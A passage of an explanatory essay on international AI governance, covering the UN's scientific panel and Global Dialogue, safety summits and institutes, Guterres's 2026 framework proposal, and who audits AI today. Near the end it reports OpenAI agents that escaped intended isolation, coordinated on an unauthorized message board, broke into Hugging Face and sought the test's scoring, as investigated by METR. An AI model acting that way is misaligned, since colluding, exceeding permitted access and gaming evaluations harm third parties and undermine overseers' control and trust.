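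The report represented a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point, so some of the 39 members may have wanted to go further. According to the United Nations, Guterres told governments that he fully supported the recommendations and called on them to "be bold".

### From compact to resolution

Governments responded within days, adopting the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future on September 22, 2024. The compact is a set of political commitments on digital technology within a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The UN website un.dk describes the two documents as the mandate for an AI governance model. In the compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The compact is not a treaty, and it left most of the details for later.

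Settling those details took another 11 months. The General Assembly created both bodies by a resolution in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. According to UN India, Guterres announced their appointment at India's AI summit in February 2026 and described them as leading experts from different regions and disciplines. They serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess existing research rather than conduct their own experiments. The panel should inform policy through its reports without telling governments which policies to choose. It has no right to inspect companies' models, so it relies mostly on what companies and researchers have published.

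The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting with no standing powers. Every UN member has a seat, and companies, scientists and civil society also take part. The panel presents its report there each year (UN News, 2025). The advisers had asked for two meetings a year, but governments agreed to one, which is slow for a technology that changes from month to month.

The resolution limits both bodies to civilian AI, which leaves the same gap as in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme.

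Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, called the panel and the dialogue "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance". But in September 2025, the week the UN launched the dialogue, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. An agency could begin work without American support, but most of the companies it would want to inspect are American.

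### The first year's work

In June 2026, soon after its members were appointed, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and that the technology was advancing faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

The panel also wrote a Preliminary Report for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say the report covers both the risks and opportunities of AI, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had urged the UN to create such a panel, so they have some reason to see the panel as a success.

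In November the panel published a brief on helping countries build their own AI expertise. It reported that AI models still work much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The panel recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find these failures. A developer in California may never notice that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Bajan, the creole of Barbados, which is a good reason to do some of the testing locally. The need for local testing also supports Marcus's idea of giving many countries the same tools, as long as someone adapts the test questions.

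Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by describing the spread of AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. But GDN Online reported that the meeting was for discussing how to set rules and that its organizers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

The Geneva meeting brought in many governments that the earlier initiatives had missed. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. His advisers had found a similar number, 118, outside all seven initiatives, though the two counts measure different things. Attending gives officials from small countries a chance to hear the evidence and meet others with the same problems, though it doesn't give those countries much influence over OpenAI or Google.

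Guterres announced several initiatives at the dialogue, including a pledge on child safety, a network for building AI expertise, a scheme for reporting AI's environmental effects, and a global fund. Two of these match his advisers' recommendations. The fund was still at an early stage four months later, when the UN's news service called it a proposal.

### What have governments done outside the UN?

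The British government was the first to take up both of Marcus's preferred comparisons. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called for a CERN for AI and something like an IAEA for AI. That same week, he and President Biden agreed to work together on AI safety, which Marcus welcomed. Sunak went on to organize a summit at Bletchley Park and set up a national institute to test AI models, but he created neither of the institutions he had called for.

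The summit took place on November 1 and 2, 2023. Governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers attended, according to UNRIC's *Secretary-General*. This was roughly the group that Marcus and Reuel wanted in their agency. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the declaration did not oblige them to take any specific action.

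At the UK's 2023 AI summit, Guterres called for a "sustained and structured conversation" and described the UN as the inclusive and universal place to have it (UN News, *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023). A series of summits with a different host each time is less structured than what he proposed. Later summits also paid less attention to safety. "Safety" had been dropped from the title by the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

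The national institutes are probably the most useful result of these summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments formed a network of them, with members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union, as GZERO Media reported. The network planned its first full meeting for San Francisco that November.

Unlike the UN's panel, these institutes can employ engineers to test models, sometimes before release. But the British and American institutes get early access through agreements with companies, not through a legal right to inspect. The network also excludes China and most of the countries that the UN's advisers identified as left out.

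The institutes' priorities have also changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it means that one of the world's best-equipped testing bodies does not do the first job on Marcus and Reuel's list.

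Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as its headquarters. China presented the plan as a way to share AI with poorer countries and coordinate rules. Many governments left out of the Western initiatives might welcome that, but the organization would have much the same trouble appearing neutral as one that relied on American control of chips.

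Guterres spoke at the same conference a year later, with President Xi Jinping attending. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reported him saying that technology that will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all of humanity", and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern it.

The American government preferred an arrangement with the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump brought AI executives to the White House, where they signed a commitment that became known as "morally binding." The agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Breaking a moral commitment may embarrass a company, but it is not grounds for a lawsuit.

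Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the pact let companies decide how much oversight they would have and what it would cover. Marcus had a similar reaction. Their objection is strong because an auditor can check only what a company has promised, and a company that writes its own promises can leave out whatever it doesn't want checked.

### A framework within a year?

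At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Days before that meeting, Guterres addressed some AI developers' calls for a pause. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". This is an argument for international verification, because companies have the same trouble trusting each other as rival governments do, but the remark did not include a call for a new agency.

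One of the candidates to succeed him used stronger language the same day. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that she wanted AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported her warning that a third world war would also involve AI.

Regulating AI like nuclear *weapons* could mean something much stricter than the IAEA-style agency Guterres had in mind in 2023. Most countries have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, while the IAEA helps them use nuclear power. A ban might suit some AI, such as systems designed to create biological weapons, but more than a billion people use AI and few would accept losing it. Whatever she meant, a Secretary-General can only ask governments to create such a regime.

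Guterres made his own most specific request on November 23, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. He called on governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to the UN's report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
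- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone

Guterres wanted governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) also reported the deadline and said an agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight could be a starting point.

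A year is very little time for governments, which needed 11 months just to turn the Global Digital Compact's promise into a resolution creating two bodies with no powers. They could probably agree on a voluntary framework by November 2027, since many already accept the general principles, but a binding one would be a remarkable achievement. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not be there to press them. Hickok and colleagues therefore consider the choice of his successor critical for AI.

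The oversight is the most important and most difficult part of the plan. The framework will add little to what the safety institutes already do unless evaluators can require companies to give them access to their models. With that power, governments will have created at least part of the inspectorate that the UN's advisers thought premature in 2024.

Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Aviation safety relies heavily on this kind of reporting. Marcus and Reuel had mentioned aviation only as a softer model of regulation. However, a shared record of failures would be useful under either of their models, and it requires less agreement than a system of inspections.

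Other speakers in Bridgetown wanted powers for individual countries. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank there, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said the switch had to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could easily refuse to sell there on those terms. Mottley would have more success if many countries made the same demand.

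In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar use of market access in their certification scheme. France belongs to the European Union, a market of about 450 million people, so a threat to deny access would exert more pressure coming from the EU than from Barbados.

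The summit ended with a Call to Action that dealt mostly with funding and urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI expertise in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable for what they build. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Marcus and Reuel had used two of these examples, and Marcus had used the third on his own, but they are obvious choices and nothing suggests that Guterres got them from the essay.

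### Who does the agency's three jobs now?

Marcus and Reuel gave three examples of jobs for the agency: auditing chatbots for bias, measuring misinformation and advising on AI agents. No single organization does all three, but various people do parts of each.

Bias audits are the easiest for outsiders to do, because they can learn a good deal by asking a chatbot the same question about a man and a woman. In March 2024, UNESCO published a study of this kind, in which one model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. UNESCO could not make the developer fix the bias. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. But this duty falls on the employer, and it does not cover an employer in Brazil who uses the same tool.

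The main difficulty with misinformation is getting data, because outsiders usually see only part of what social media companies know about how far a false story has spread. Since October 2025, European Union law has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, and the European Commission can fine a platform that refuses. This is the strongest right of access available for any of the three jobs, but it covers only risks in the European Union and does not produce the regular worldwide estimate that Marcus and Reuel wanted. The UN's panel could bring such studies together, but it cannot require platforms to give it data.

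The best test of the third job came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

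METR explained a new kind of incident to the public within weeks, which is roughly what Marcus and Reuel had wanted from experts on call. A treaty organization would have struggled to respond that quickly, so the case supports their view that a nonprofit could do some of the agency's work.

It also shows how little a nonprofit can insist on, because METR had to agree on its questions with OpenAI and work with limited access. After a plane crash, national laws based on ICAO's standards give investigators access to the wreckage and flight recorders, so they don't have to negotiate with the airline. A similar law for AI incidents would let a group like METR choose its own questions, and governments could pass one without waiting for an international agency.

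| Task | Who does it now | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing chatbots for bias | Companies, universities, hired auditors and occasionally UNESCO | Anyone can compare a public chatbot's answers, but seeing inside the model usually requires the company's consent | Mostly none, apart from local rules such as New York City's, which bind employers |
| Measuring misinformation | Academic researchers and fact-checkers, with the UN's panel able to review their published work | Approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms in the European Union, but elsewhere they depend largely on what platforms share | The European Commission can fine platforms that break its rules, while the UN's panel has no powers |
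| Guidance on AI agents | AI companies, national safety institutes and nonprofits such as METR | Whatever the company agrees to, which for METR was six days at OpenAI and seven questions | METR could publish its findings, subject to OpenAI's removal of nonpublic information, but could not order any changes |
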